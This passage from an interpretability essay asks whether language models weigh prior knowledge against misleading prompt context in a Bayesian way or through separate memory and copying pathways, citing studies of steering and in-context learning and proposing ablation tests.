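Suppose the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.90 and London 0.01 without the false statement. The prior odds of London against Warsaw are 1 to 90, and their natural logarithm is −4.50. Suppose also that the false statement is 200 times as likely in texts that then say "London" as in texts that then say "Warsaw". The logarithm of 200 is 5.30, so the log posterior odds are −4.50 + 5.30 = 0.80. London is now about 2.2 times as probable as Warsaw, or 69% to 31% if these are the only two answers counted.

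The difference between two answers' logits is the log odds between them, and it is also a sum of contributions. If London leads by 0.80, that lead could be the sum of −4.50 from recall and +5.30 from copying, or it could be the total from heads that all respond to both sources. The odds would be the same in either case. Both readings predict an additive result, so finding one cannot favour either.

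The Stroop model shows how close the readings are, since its two separate pathways can together compute a single distribution by weighing evidence. Its response units use the logistic function, which converts log odds into a probability. In the earlier example of the word GREEN in red ink, the "red" unit received 1.35 from the colour and −0.50 from the word. In Bayesian terms, the colour multiplies the odds of "red" by 3.86 and the word multiplies them by 0.61. The product is 2.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70, the same as the unit's activation. McClelland, who co-wrote the paper on the model, later developed this Bayesian interpretation for connectionist networks in general.

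### How well the Bayesian form fits

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the additive form on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions, and the researchers also steered the model towards or away from that persona by adding a vector to its activations. They modelled the result as

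log odds of the persona's answer = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples and b is the log prior odds. The constant a sets the effect of steering, γ sets the weight of the examples, and α makes each further example count for less. With α = 0.5, for instance, going from 4 examples to 16 would double the evidence instead of quadrupling it.

The formula predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior and examples as added evidence. But the formula would fit equally well if two separate pathways fed the same logits, and the researchers left open how the model carries out the calculation. Xie and colleagues also found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, both learned from examples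 in the prompt on their synthetic data, so the behaviour does not depend on a particular arrangement of attention heads.

Some evidence contradicts the stronger claim that language models perform exact Bayesian inference. If the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same on average as it adds examples drawn from those predictions. This is called the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work showing that language models violate it. The violation rules out exact Bayesian learning in those tests, but a model could still weigh evidence approximately. It also does not support separate pathways.

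Redefined words provide another test. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026), another version of the study that defined "doctor" as "forest", mentions the Bayesian interpretation. The slope between prior strength and interference is 0.114, far below the 1 expected if the definition only added evidence to an unchanged prior.

The low slope is consistent with a weakened pathway that still influences the answer, but it could also come from uncertainty about whether the definition applies. A model that gave some probability to each possibility would average two distributions, so the slope could lie anywhere between zero and one.

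### Results that would favour one reading

The Bayesian reading is mostly about how the model's answer depends on prior knowledge and the prompt, while the pathway reading is mostly about which components produce that dependence. They conflict only if the Bayesian reading includes the further claim that the model has no separable parts, or the pathway reading includes the further claim that the parts combine in a way that no sensible weighing of evidence could explain.

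Gong and colleagues' comparison of joint and separate removals could test whether the pathways are separate. A researcher would remove the supposed memory heads, the supposed context heads, and then both, with the normalisation held fixed. If the pathways are separate, removing the context heads should lower London's logit by the same amount whether or not the memory heads are present. A fall of 5 in one case and 2 in the other would mean that the two groups depend on each other. But later suppression or self-repair could also produce this difference, so a constant effect across many facts would be stronger evidence for separation than a changing effect would be against it.

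To test whether a model weighs evidence, a researcher could attribute the same false statement to an atlas in one prompt and to a notorious liar in another. A model that weighs evidence should shift towards London much more for the atlas. If the prompt also makes clear that the statement is irrelevant, the statement should have a likelihood ratio of 1 and so add nothing to the log odds. If it still had an influence, and that influence was the same whatever the statement's credibility, a leak from an unattended pathway would explain this more easily than the weighing of evidence would.
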